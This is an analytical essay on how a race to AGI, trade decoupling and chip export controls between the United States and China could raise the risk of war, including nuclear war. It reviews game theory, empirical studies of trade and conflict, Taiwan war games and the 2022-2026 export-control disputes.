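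In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI companies and governments to protect important projects better over time, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a government would have only missiles left. It might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there, and so risk nuclear escalation. Progress in algorithms and hardware would also eventually make big data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that sabotage can gain only some years, which they hope governments would use to reach a deal on verification.

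### Racing and nuclear danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests, even if that country is likely to win. One reason they give is that a race makes nuclear war more likely. It gives the losing side a motive for preventive attack, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others. It also increases hostility and leaves diplomats less time to calm a crisis or negotiate limits. Better technical control of AI would not remove this danger, because rivals would fear an AI that reliably obeys its owner.

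Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a game between two states. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs step by step, and stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Each figure below is one state's payoff.

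| Assumptions | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings severe shared risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive lead is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is always the better choice. In the last row, a state does better to show restraint if its rival does (5 against 3) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If we take the numbers literally, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 4 instead of 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

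The severe risks in the second row don't change anyone's decision by themselves, because a state can believe that a race may end in disaster for everybody and still race if it thinks being left behind would be worse. The conclusion changes only with the later assumptions that a decisive lead is doubtful and that cooperation is possible and valuable, which a supporter of racing would dispute.

Other game theory research also finds some room for cooperation. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the United States and China as facing a choice about whether to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends models of the race to include shared dangers, such as misuse of AI and systems with the wrong goals, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. But governments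 that both fear a disaster may still disagree about how likely it is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about sabotage as an alternative to racing. Sabotage might slow AI development and give diplomacy more time, but it could also lead to war. They say they cannot tell whether a regime of mutual sabotage or an open race would be more likely to cause nuclear escalation.

### A secure lead

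The opposing view is that a strong enough leader in the race need not fear attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly been influential in Washington, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival depends on getting it first. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could protect such a lead by hardening its AI projects, hiding their progress, and committing in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a regime of mutual sabotage without clear rules.

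The earlier sums show both the appeal of this strategy and its weakness. Suppose the leader now has an 80% chance of success, so its rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.80 × 50 = 40. The leader's defences would let an attack remove only half of that danger, and its threats raise the chance of war to 20%. The rival's expected loss from attacking is then 5 + 40 + 20 = 65, so it waits. But before the defences and threats are in place, the expected loss from attacking is only 25, and an attack could remove the whole danger. A secure lead may well deter attack once it exists, but the rival has a strong reason to strike while it can see the leader building one.

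Lax security at AI companies could make war less likely, because a rival that can steal a model has less need to destroy the building that houses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, and the fifth is needed to keep out a determined major state. Better security takes away the rival's least violent way of keeping up, although it also keeps dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists.

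### Making the lead matter less

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways other than threats to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it.

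In the original example, these measures would reduce the 50 units that a government expects to lose if its rival succeeds. If that loss fell to 20, the expected loss from waiting would be only 8, and the government would hold back even if it put the chance of war at 5%. It would not have to trust its rival or see inside the rival's laboratories. But the approach depends on defences that work against weapons nobody has yet built, and it fails if a lead in AI would let the rival overcome them.

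Many writers doubt that developing advanced AI first would give a country a lasting advantage. One argument published in Lawfare is that the race has no finish line, because new weapons have always spread to other states able to build them and software is even easier to copy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate benefits from AI over many years but lose some of them to accidents and misuse. On that view, a country that copes well with failures may overtake one that developed the technology first.

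Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, agrees that technological advantages do not last, because others copy them or develop something better. But he expects the next 15 years to become intrinsically more dangerous, partly because AI can track mobile targets, including many missiles. Even a brief lead could be enough to start a war if it exposed a rival's nuclear forces.

### What governments have done

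American officials describe AI as a race that someone will win. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put winning the race in its title. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, national security circles see a sprint to AGI that will be decided within a few years.

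Governments have behaved much more calmly than an all-or-nothing race for AGI would suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between rival companies and countries, and that anyone could download many leading models. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it to be racing for AGI. A government that expected to lose everything if another country built AGI first would surely guard its models and scientists more closely.

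US restrictions on chip exports to China are a serious attempt to slow a rival, but they are far less aggressive than a strike on a data centre. Iran targeted Amazon data centres, but that doesn't show that a government would bomb one to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence.

The calm may also have less comforting explanations. Governments may be slow to act on what they believe, or they may be secretly spying on AI companies and preparing sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. The calm is therefore decent evidence that leaders don't yet consider a decisive lead imminent, but we can infer little from it about what they would do if they changed their minds. Faster progress in AI makes them more likely to do so and leaves less time to check whether the new view is justified.

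In autumn 2026 AI companies themselves called for slower development. The American government's stated aim is still to win the race, although the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A company's call does little to reassure a foreign government, which has to consider that the company may be bluffing or that Washington may overrule it. In the example, Beijing would lower its 40% estimate only if it could check that the training runs had slowed.

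## Whether breaking trade ties makes war more likely

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can refuse to sell it chips instead of bombing its data centres. It may also cut other trade to depend less on the rival. Both steps could make a later war more likely by leaving the two countries with less to lose. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey believed in such a link. Researchers have tested it on large datasets since 1980 and still disagree.

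### Three theories

Liberal theory holds that trade promotes peace because war interrupts it. Realists reply that a trading partner can cut off supplies, so a country that depends on foreign oil or food may try to seize supplies of its own. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016) finds considerable evidence for both views.

Even if trade gives a country more to lose from war, and so makes it less willing to fight, its enemy may notice this and push harder. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that trade could therefore make war either more or less likely overall.

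Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia thinks leaders have reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue, but may go to war before they become weaker if they expect a rival to cut them off. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three political scientists' reviews of his book *Economic Interdependence and War*, along with his reply.

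In Copeland's example, a country would produce 100 units without trade and 110 with it. Its industries come to rely on the trade, so if its partner stops trading, output falls to 85. With invented odds of 50% that trade will last, its leaders would expect 97.5 units, less than if they had never traded. If they believed that a war to secure supplies would leave them with 95 units after all its costs, they would prefer war once they thought the chance of continued trade was below 40%.

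Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a country that loses its trade can rebuild its old industries and recover its earlier economic strength. Copeland answers that its rivals will have grown in the meantime, and that great powers care about their relative position. His answer is convincing only for leaders who already see those rivals as a danger.

If Copeland is right, talk of a trade ban can raise the risk of war even while trade is at a record level, so the risk will not show up in current trade figures.

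### 1914 and 1941

Norman Angell argued shortly before the First World War that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to be worthwhile. Britain and Germany were important trading partners and went to war anyway. Trade therefore does not guarantee peace, but it could still have lowered the odds of war.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the liberal theory on 1914. They argue that in the decades before the war, the closely connected powers of western Europe usually settled their crises, and that the crisis that led to war began further east, among countries with weaker economic ties. Alliances then brought in the others. Copeland puts more weight on German fears about Russia's growth and about future access to markets and raw materials. The war had so many causes that a historian can fit any of the three theories to it.

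The 1941 case is clearer. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from the United States. Japan tried three times to restore the trade through diplomacy. Copeland dates Japan's decisive move towards war to late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. Japan's leaders expected the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union to outgrow Japan if it waited.

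Japan's ambitions predated the embargo, however. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. Shea points out that a deal to restore the oil would probably have led to a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union. Copeland agrees, and thinks Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent such an attack, because the Soviet Union needed its forces to fight Hitler. On this reading, the embargo influenced whom Japan attacked but not whether it attacked. Lehmann (2009) likewise concludes that the embargo was deliberate, and traces it to a policy dating from the years after the First World War.

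Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, adds that Japanese politics had already removed many cautious people from power, some by assassination. Those who remained chose a war that many of them expected to lose, but different leaders might have accepted the loss of oil.

Copeland claims that his theory fits 86.7% of the cases from 1790 to 1991 that he examined. Fordham replies that all these cases were crises, wars or the periods leading up to them. Copeland left out long stretches of peace, such as relations between the United States and Britain after their quarrel over Venezuela in 1895–96. If trade helped to keep that peace, a study of crises would not show it.

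### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can include years without disputes. Most use yearly data on pairs of countries to test whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarised disputes. Such disputes range from a display of force to a full war, which researchers usually define as a conflict with at least 1,000 military deaths.

The best-known evidence that trade reduces conflict comes from *The Kantian Peace*, by John Oneal and Bruce Russett. Using data for 1885 to 1992, they found that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations each significantly reduced the chance of a dispute. The finding also held outside the Cold War.

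In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 1870 to 1938. Low or moderate trade dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. Dependence had no detectable effect on wars. Her data covered 270 disputes but only 14 wars, so she could have missed even a fairly large effect on wars.

Gartzke shifted the focus from trade in goods to investment. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) he found that countries with open capital markets had fewer disputes, and that the apparent peace between democracies largely disappeared once he accounted for markets, economic development and shared interests. Investors can move money out of a country within hours of its leader making a threat. A leader who stands by the threat despite that loss shows that he means it, and governments that can judge each other's resolve have less need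 to test it by fighting. If Gartzke is right, limits on investment may raise the risk of war more than tariffs do.

The most persuasive recent evidence comes from *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1962 to 2014. Better aircraft made air freight cheaper, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 km, while the direct air route is under 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Politics did not decide which pairs had long sea routes, so if trade and peace both grew faster where air freight helped most, trade probably caused some of the peace.

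Doubling the trade between two countries is estimated to reduce the chance of a militarised conflict between them by about 30%, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The article is not an independent assessment, because Christopher Meissner co-wrote it and is also an author of the study. It reports a similar result from a separate test based on the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

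*Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) puts the frequency of disputes between countries less than 1,000 km apart at about 1.9% a year since 1816. A 30% reduction would lower that to about 1.3%. Most of those disputes were not wars.

The study is a limited guide to decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade with a rival. It measures what happened when trade grew because transport became cheaper. A government that cuts trade on purpose also tells its rival something about its intentions, which Copeland thinks matter most. Cheaper flights also carried tourists, students and officials, who may account for some of the peace.

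In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Ahsan, Panza and Song used changes in wind and storms to isolate the effect of Atlantic trade from the mid-17th to the early 19th century. They estimate that the growth of this trade cut the likelihood of new conflicts within Europe by about 14%, from a base of 2.3%. Rising wages and shrinking armies may be part of the reason.

### Why the studies disagree

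Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. Barbieri measured trade with one partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of the country's whole economy. Suppose a fairly closed country has total trade worth 5% of its economy, half of it with one neighbour. Its dependence on that neighbour is 50% by Barbieri's measure but 2.5% by Oneal and Russett's. A very open country whose total trade equals the size of its economy, with a tenth of that trade going to one partner, scores 10% on both. Barbieri's measure therefore ranks the closed country as more dependent than the open one, while Oneal and Russett's ranks it as less dependent.

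Oneal and Russett answered their critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), using data for 1950 to 1992. They maintained that trade still reduced conflict.

The results also depend on which countries are compared. Neighbours trade a lot and have more to quarrel about, such as borders and rivers, so a simple comparison can make trade look dangerous. Distant countries such as Bolivia and Mongolia hardly trade and never fight, and including thousands of such pairs can hide an effect among pairs that might fight. Thoenig criticises early work for ignoring lasting differences between pairs. A better test is to follow the same two countries over time and check whether they have fewer disputes when they trade more.

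War also reduces trade, which can make it look as if low trade caused the war. Thoenig cites an estimate that, from 1870 to 1997, war cut trade between the countries fighting by 85% and their trade with neutral countries by 12%. Trade takes about ten years to recover. Milder hostility can also reduce trade. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade between countries at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

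Trade with third countries also makes the evidence harder to interpret. When two rivals each trade widely with the rest of the world, a war between them does them less economic damage, because each can buy elsewhere what it can no longer make itself or import from the other. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in data for 1950 to 2000 that trade between two countries lowered the chance of conflict between them, while trade with everyone else raised it. A study that combines the two kinds of trade may therefore show no effect, because they can offset each other.

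Vincent Vicard's result for 1950 to 1991 is less encouraging. He separated the start of a dispute from its escalation and found that trade between two countries had no significant effect on escalation. But membership of a customs union or common market cut the chance that a dispute would become a war by about two-thirds, perhaps because leaders who meet regularly understand one another better.

On balance, the newer and better-designed studies support the liberal theory for an average pair of countries, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen between two particular great powers.

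### Simulating a break between the United States and China

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) combines a model of world trade with a model of negotiation. In the negotiation model, two governments have a dispute, and each privately knows how much a war would hurt it. The one that admits that war would hurt it more has to make a concession, so both have reason to understate the harm. If they understate it too much, the talks fail and they fight. Trade makes this less likely by increasing the harm that war would actually do to both.

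Thoenig's earlier version is simple enough to work through by hand. He assumes a conventional war that reduces each side's productivity by 8% and makes trade between them 46.1% more expensive. The costs of war to the two sides, as a percentage of consumption, then add up to approximately

combined cost = 16 + 0.461 × trade with each other − 0.054 × trade with everyone else

Trade here means the two countries' import shares added together, in percent. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully is

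(combined cost ÷ 16.3)², up to a maximum of 100%

Thoenig chose the figure of 16.3 to match the spread of war costs across many pairs of countries. With trade data for 2018, the formula gives these results:

| Pair | Trade with each other | Trade with everyone else | Combined cost of war | Chance of settling a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 8.6% | 37.8% | 17.9% | 100% |
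| Russia and Ukraine | 7.3% | 65.5% | 15.8% | 94% |
| India and Pakistan | 0.8% | 45.2% | 13.9% | 73% |

If the United States and China halved their trade with each other and changed nothing else, the combined cost would fall to 15.9% and the chance of a peaceful settlement to about 96%. If they replaced the lost trade with imports from other countries, the chance would be about 93%.

Thoenig presents these percentages as illustrations, and the Russian case shows why they should not be taken literally. His model gives Russia and Ukraine a 100% chance of settling any dispute until 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. The model assumes that neither government values territory or prestige enough to fight for it.

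Mayer and colleagues use a more detailed model that includes supply chains. They find that the cost of a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 points of that, and most of the rest comes from the physical damage they assume. American tariffs on Chinese goods would reduce the cost of war to the United States, which would strengthen its bargaining position but also make negotiations more likely to break down. The best tariff is 13% for a government concerned only with peacetime income, but 8% once the risk of war is included.

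That result depends on how safe the world is to begin with. Mayer and colleagues set the chance of a peaceful settlement in 2018 at 100%, because they had no good way to estimate it. If that chance were below 60%, the best tariff would be above 13%, since a country that expects war has reason to reduce its losses in advance.

In the 2026 podcast *The Safety Paradox* (Phillips and Méjean), Méjean estimates that raising tariffs by 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2%. This presumably means two percentage points, because the underlying model starts from zero risk. The estimate applies only once a serious dispute has begun. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the model, but an increase of that size in the risk of war between nuclear powers would still be alarming.

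### Too few nuclear pairs

None of this work provides much direct evidence about nuclear powers. The nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, out of more than 18,000 pairs of countries. Many of the 36 are allies or have no serious quarrel. Researchers commonly count only one conflict between two nuclear powers as a war, the one between India and Pakistan in 1999. An effect found in the other pairs might be absent in these 36, and the statistics would look the same.

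Nuclear weapons could make trade nearly irrelevant to decisions about war. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, trade accounts for about a tenth of what the United States would lose in a conventional war. If leaders expected a nuclear war that would destroy half the economy, lost trade would add very little to their expected losses.

Leaders seldom choose a nuclear war outright, though. They choose smaller steps, such as a blockade or an air strike, and hope the other side will stop there. The loss of trade could still weigh heavily in the decision to take the first step, because even a limited clash would cause it. So trade may reduce nuclear danger mainly by discouraging the early steps, and the studies of ordinary disputes are more relevant to those steps than to a nuclear launch.

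### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan connects all three risks. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, the United States might defend it, and both have nuclear weapons. Taiwan also makes most of the chips that run advanced AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2019. New factories in the United States have begun to reduce the dependence on Taiwan.

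People who call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield" make the liberal argument. China buys Taiwanese chips, and a war would stop the supply. The United States needs the factories even more, which gives it a reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, and a blockade without a war about half as much. It put China's losses at around 17% of its output in a war and 9% in a blockade.

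Taiwan's chip factories would be hard to use after a conquest, which weakens the realist argument that they are a prize. They need machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

China could gain by cutting off other countries' supply of Taiwanese chips. American export controls already keep it from buying many of the best ones, so it would lose less than it once would have if the factories stopped, while American AI companies would lose their main source. If Beijing feared that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, it could blockade Taiwan to slow the American programme without striking American soil. This is the most direct way that trade restrictions and the AI race could together raise the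 risk of nuclear war. Beijing would have to value that delay enough to accept enormous losses, and no public evidence shows that it does.

China's expectations about trade are important in Copeland's theory. The threat of sanctions can deter China from attacking only if its leaders believe that trade will continue as long as they do not attack. American writing on the subject could convince them that the United States will cut them off whatever they do. *Desperate Measures* (2020), a study of economic isolation in wartime, notes that some American strategists favour blocking the Strait of Malacca in a war to stop China's oil supply.

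Beijing may also value Taiwan too much for economic losses to deter it from war. In Thoenig's model, peace between the United States and China is no longer guaranteed if the two governments together value fighting at more than 1.6% of consumption. Chinese leaders have long described unification as a national mission and could easily value it at more than that.

### War games that reached nuclear use

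Several war games about Taiwan have ended with a team using nuclear weapons. In one that the Center for a New American Security ran in 2022, the team playing China exploded a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, held an exercise with 15 participants in October 2025. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a war over Taiwan in 2030, 100 times for each of four scenarios. In the baseline, China won 32% of the runs and the United States 21%. The remaining runs ended in negotiation (24%), stalemate (21%) or catastrophic escalation (2%). The United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%.

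In another scenario, where the United States had more short-range and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region, it won 35% of the runs, and China used nuclear weapons first in about 10%. When the United States began with a nuclear strike on the invasion force, 13.7% of runs ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs more nuclear weapons in the region and should plan for using them first.

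The simulations are weak evidence for that advice. A single model played both sides, using a theory of escalation and exercise data that Keay and Peters had supplied, so its answers partly reflect what they already believed. The fall in Chinese first use from 15% to 10% could also be chance in samples of 100 runs. And the scenario with more American weapons includes no matching Chinese build-up, although China would surely respond.

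Peters works on nuclear deterrence at Heritage, and the exercise supports a policy he favours. A game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2024, led to different advice, which was to offer China a way out. Players felt the strongest pressure to use nuclear weapons when China's invasion was failing, and the organisers judged that American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to prevent their use. CSIS and the Center for a New American Security both take money from defence companies, which gain from public concern about a war with China, but this funding gives them no obvious reason to recommend offering China a way out.

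These games show that informed players can find a path from a conventional war over Taiwan to nuclear use. They start when the war is imminent or under way, so they cannot show whether more trade would have prevented it.

### India and Pakistan with little to lose

India and Pakistan had almost no trade to protect when they fought in May 2025. India had imposed duties of 200% on Pakistani goods in February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, and Pakistan suspended most of the remaining trade that August. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched strikes on 7 May, and a ceasefire ended the fighting on 10 May.

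India and Pakistan trade little and fight often, which is consistent with the liberal theory. Thoenig counts 38 militarised disputes between them up to 2014. But they fought repeatedly over Kashmir long before the 2019 break in trade, and their trade was already so small that the break changed little. In Thoenig's model, ending their trade altogether lowers the chance of settling a dispute only from 73% to about 69%.

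The fighting also stopped after four days, even though the two countries had little trade with each other to protect. Fear of nuclear escalation and pressure from abroad probably helped. President Trump said he had used the prospect of trade with the United States to persuade both sides to stop, though India denied that trade had come up. If his account is right, trade with a third country can restrain a war between two others, contrary to what the studies find on average.

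The earlier break in trade may also have done harm by leaving India with fewer ways to respond without force. A government under pressure to punish a neighbour can begin by closing the border to its goods, but India had used up most of that option six years before. After the killings, it shut the main land crossing and suspended a treaty on sharing river water, and two weeks later it launched air and missile strikes.

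## How trade restrictions and AI affect each other

Rivalry over AI has already cut off some of the trade between the United States and China. In October 2022 the US government stopped sales of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers, and over the next three years each government restricted more of what the other needed. By October 2025 China was preparing to limit exports of metals that American carmakers depended on, and President Trump was threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The two governments then agreed to a truce, which was strained but still in force in early December 2026.

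These were real restrictions with known dates and effects, so they are better evidence of how AI and trade affect each other than surveys or war games are. They also partly test the view that these risks compound. If they do, we would expect each restriction to provoke a harsher one.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that dependence between trading countries is often lopsided, whereas the liberal theory of trade assumes that it runs both ways, so both sides hesitate to break it off. As networks of money, data and goods grow, much of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can use it against other countries. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

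The United States and its allies have taken information from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, and have also cut adversaries off from it. On the internet, US security agencies collected huge amounts of data from American companies, but the government had no legal means of ordering those companies to disconnect other countries. To use a network in both ways, a government therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub.

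In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) describes the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near-monopoly to do this, not just a lead in the market. By his figures, the American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. The United States and China thus each control a chokepoint in the supply of something the other badly needs.

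A chokepoint tends to become less effective as it is used. Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to look for ways around it, and they noted that an American ban on supplying the Chinese company ZTE seemed to make Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China had already set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so some of its later progress would have come without any American controls.

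### Chip controls and redesigned chips

The US export controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the machines for making advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive export control action in decades. The United States had previously aimed to stay a few generations ahead of China. In a speech quoted in Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the new aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

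The first export rules were based partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia quickly cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling its chips. The Congressional Research Service describes Nvidia adapting in the same way after each new rule.

| American step | What Nvidia did next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: restricts the A100 and H100 | Slows the links between chips and sells them as the A800 and H800 | About a month for the A800, over five months for the H800 |
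| October 2023: restricts the A800 and H800 | Announces the H20, L20 and L2 | About a month |
| April 2025: requires a licence for the H20 | Plans a further modified H20 and a new chip, the B30 | About a month |

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains that the 2023 update came after officials concluded that the original rules still let China buy chips for training models close to the cutting edge. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, had used H800s. The new rules used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Slowing the links between chips doesn't change that score.

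Smugglers and cloud companies provided other ways around the rules. CSIS reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips had reached China by late 2023. It also cites a Center for a New American Security finding that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among the buyers. In July 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university that Washington had blacklisted over supercomputing and related nuclear activities. Concern about nuclear weapons is therefore one of Washington's motives for some of these controls, although weapons laboratories designed warheads for decades on much weaker computers.

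China has found it much harder to replace some other parts of the supply chain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who consider it a key chokepoint for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

### China's minerals and the Nexperia dispute

In December 2024 Washington restricted memory chip exports and added 140 Chinese organisations to its trade blacklist, and Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip factories and weapons makers use all three. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw the ban as retaliation. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American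 government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's basic gallium but mines only 36% of its antimony, so only gallium is a chokepoint by Fishman's test.

This is good evidence that competition over AI can directly damage trade in other goods. It is hard to explain on the shared-cause view because, although rivalry lies behind both measures, the American chip rules also seem to have prompted the Chinese ban. The next round of restrictions, in April 2025, had less to do with AI. China put controls on seven rare earths after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

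China's hold over rare earths comes from refining. In 2024 China mined 60% of the supply used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Other countries mined 40% but refined only 9%, so if stocks held steady, more than three-quarters of what they mined must have gone to China for refining. Opening another mine in Australia or California does little to reduce this dependence without a new refinery, which takes years to build.

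In May 2025 Washington told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies. In October China extended its controls to some industrial diamonds and battery technology. It also planned to review case by case any export of rare earths for making the most advanced chips. *An age of coercion* (The Signal, 2026) reports that one in three companies surveyed by the European Union's chamber of commerce in China said they were looking to move their sourcing.

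Another dispute that autumn involved Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It makes cheap chips of the simplest kind, such as diodes and transistors, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company because it feared losing Nexperia's production and know-how. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America. A carmaker can buy similar parts elsewhere, but it has to test them before fitting them, which often takes months.

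Governments that had spent three years treating advanced chips as a security matter had become more willing to intervene in ordinary ones, such as Nexperia's, which have almost nothing to do with AI. The dispute over Nexperia also showed that a basic part can be a chokepoint, at least for a few months, if nobody has approved a substitute.

### The 2025 truce

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to ease trade restrictions when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, promised general licences for rare earths and other minerals, and said it would end investigations of American chip companies. The United States dropped its threatened 100% tariff, cut another tariff from 20% to 10%, and paused an expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies. The White House also said that China would let Nexperia's plants resume shipments, according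 to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

The truce suggests that trade conflict between great powers doesn't always keep escalating. The United States and China had retaliated against each other for months, but both backed away from the most damaging steps, apparently because those steps would so soon have hurt their own factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* notes that China's mineral controls threatened to shut down the American car industry and complicate military production. The European Union, which made no such threat, accepted high American tariffs. Europeans attribute this to their dependence on the United States for defence, so the two cases aren't fully comparable, but China clearly did better because it could inflict serious damage in return.

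This resembles deterrence between nuclear powers, but a government can impose a mineral ban, see what happens and lift it a month later. Washington and Beijing could each learn how much pressure the other would bear by applying some, which nobody can safely do with nuclear weapons. The truce is therefore an encouraging sign for trade disputes but much weaker evidence of how a military crisis would go.

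Both governments also learned from it that exploiting chokepoints works. The Council on Foreign Relations considers China's successful resistance a more important precedent than the tariffs. China won concessions by withholding magnets and may well try it again.

In the bargaining, American officials also exchanged some chip controls for trade concessions, though they had presented the controls as a security measure. The compounding view tends to overlook this effect. In August 2025 the government had also allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds. Some former officials objected to negotiating over national security. If the controls slow dangerous uses of AI, trade pressure can increase the danger by weakening the controls.

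### Chips that China turned away

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to think such sales could slow China's drive for chip independence while it remained unable to buy newer chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set by a January 2026 rule: exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff there.

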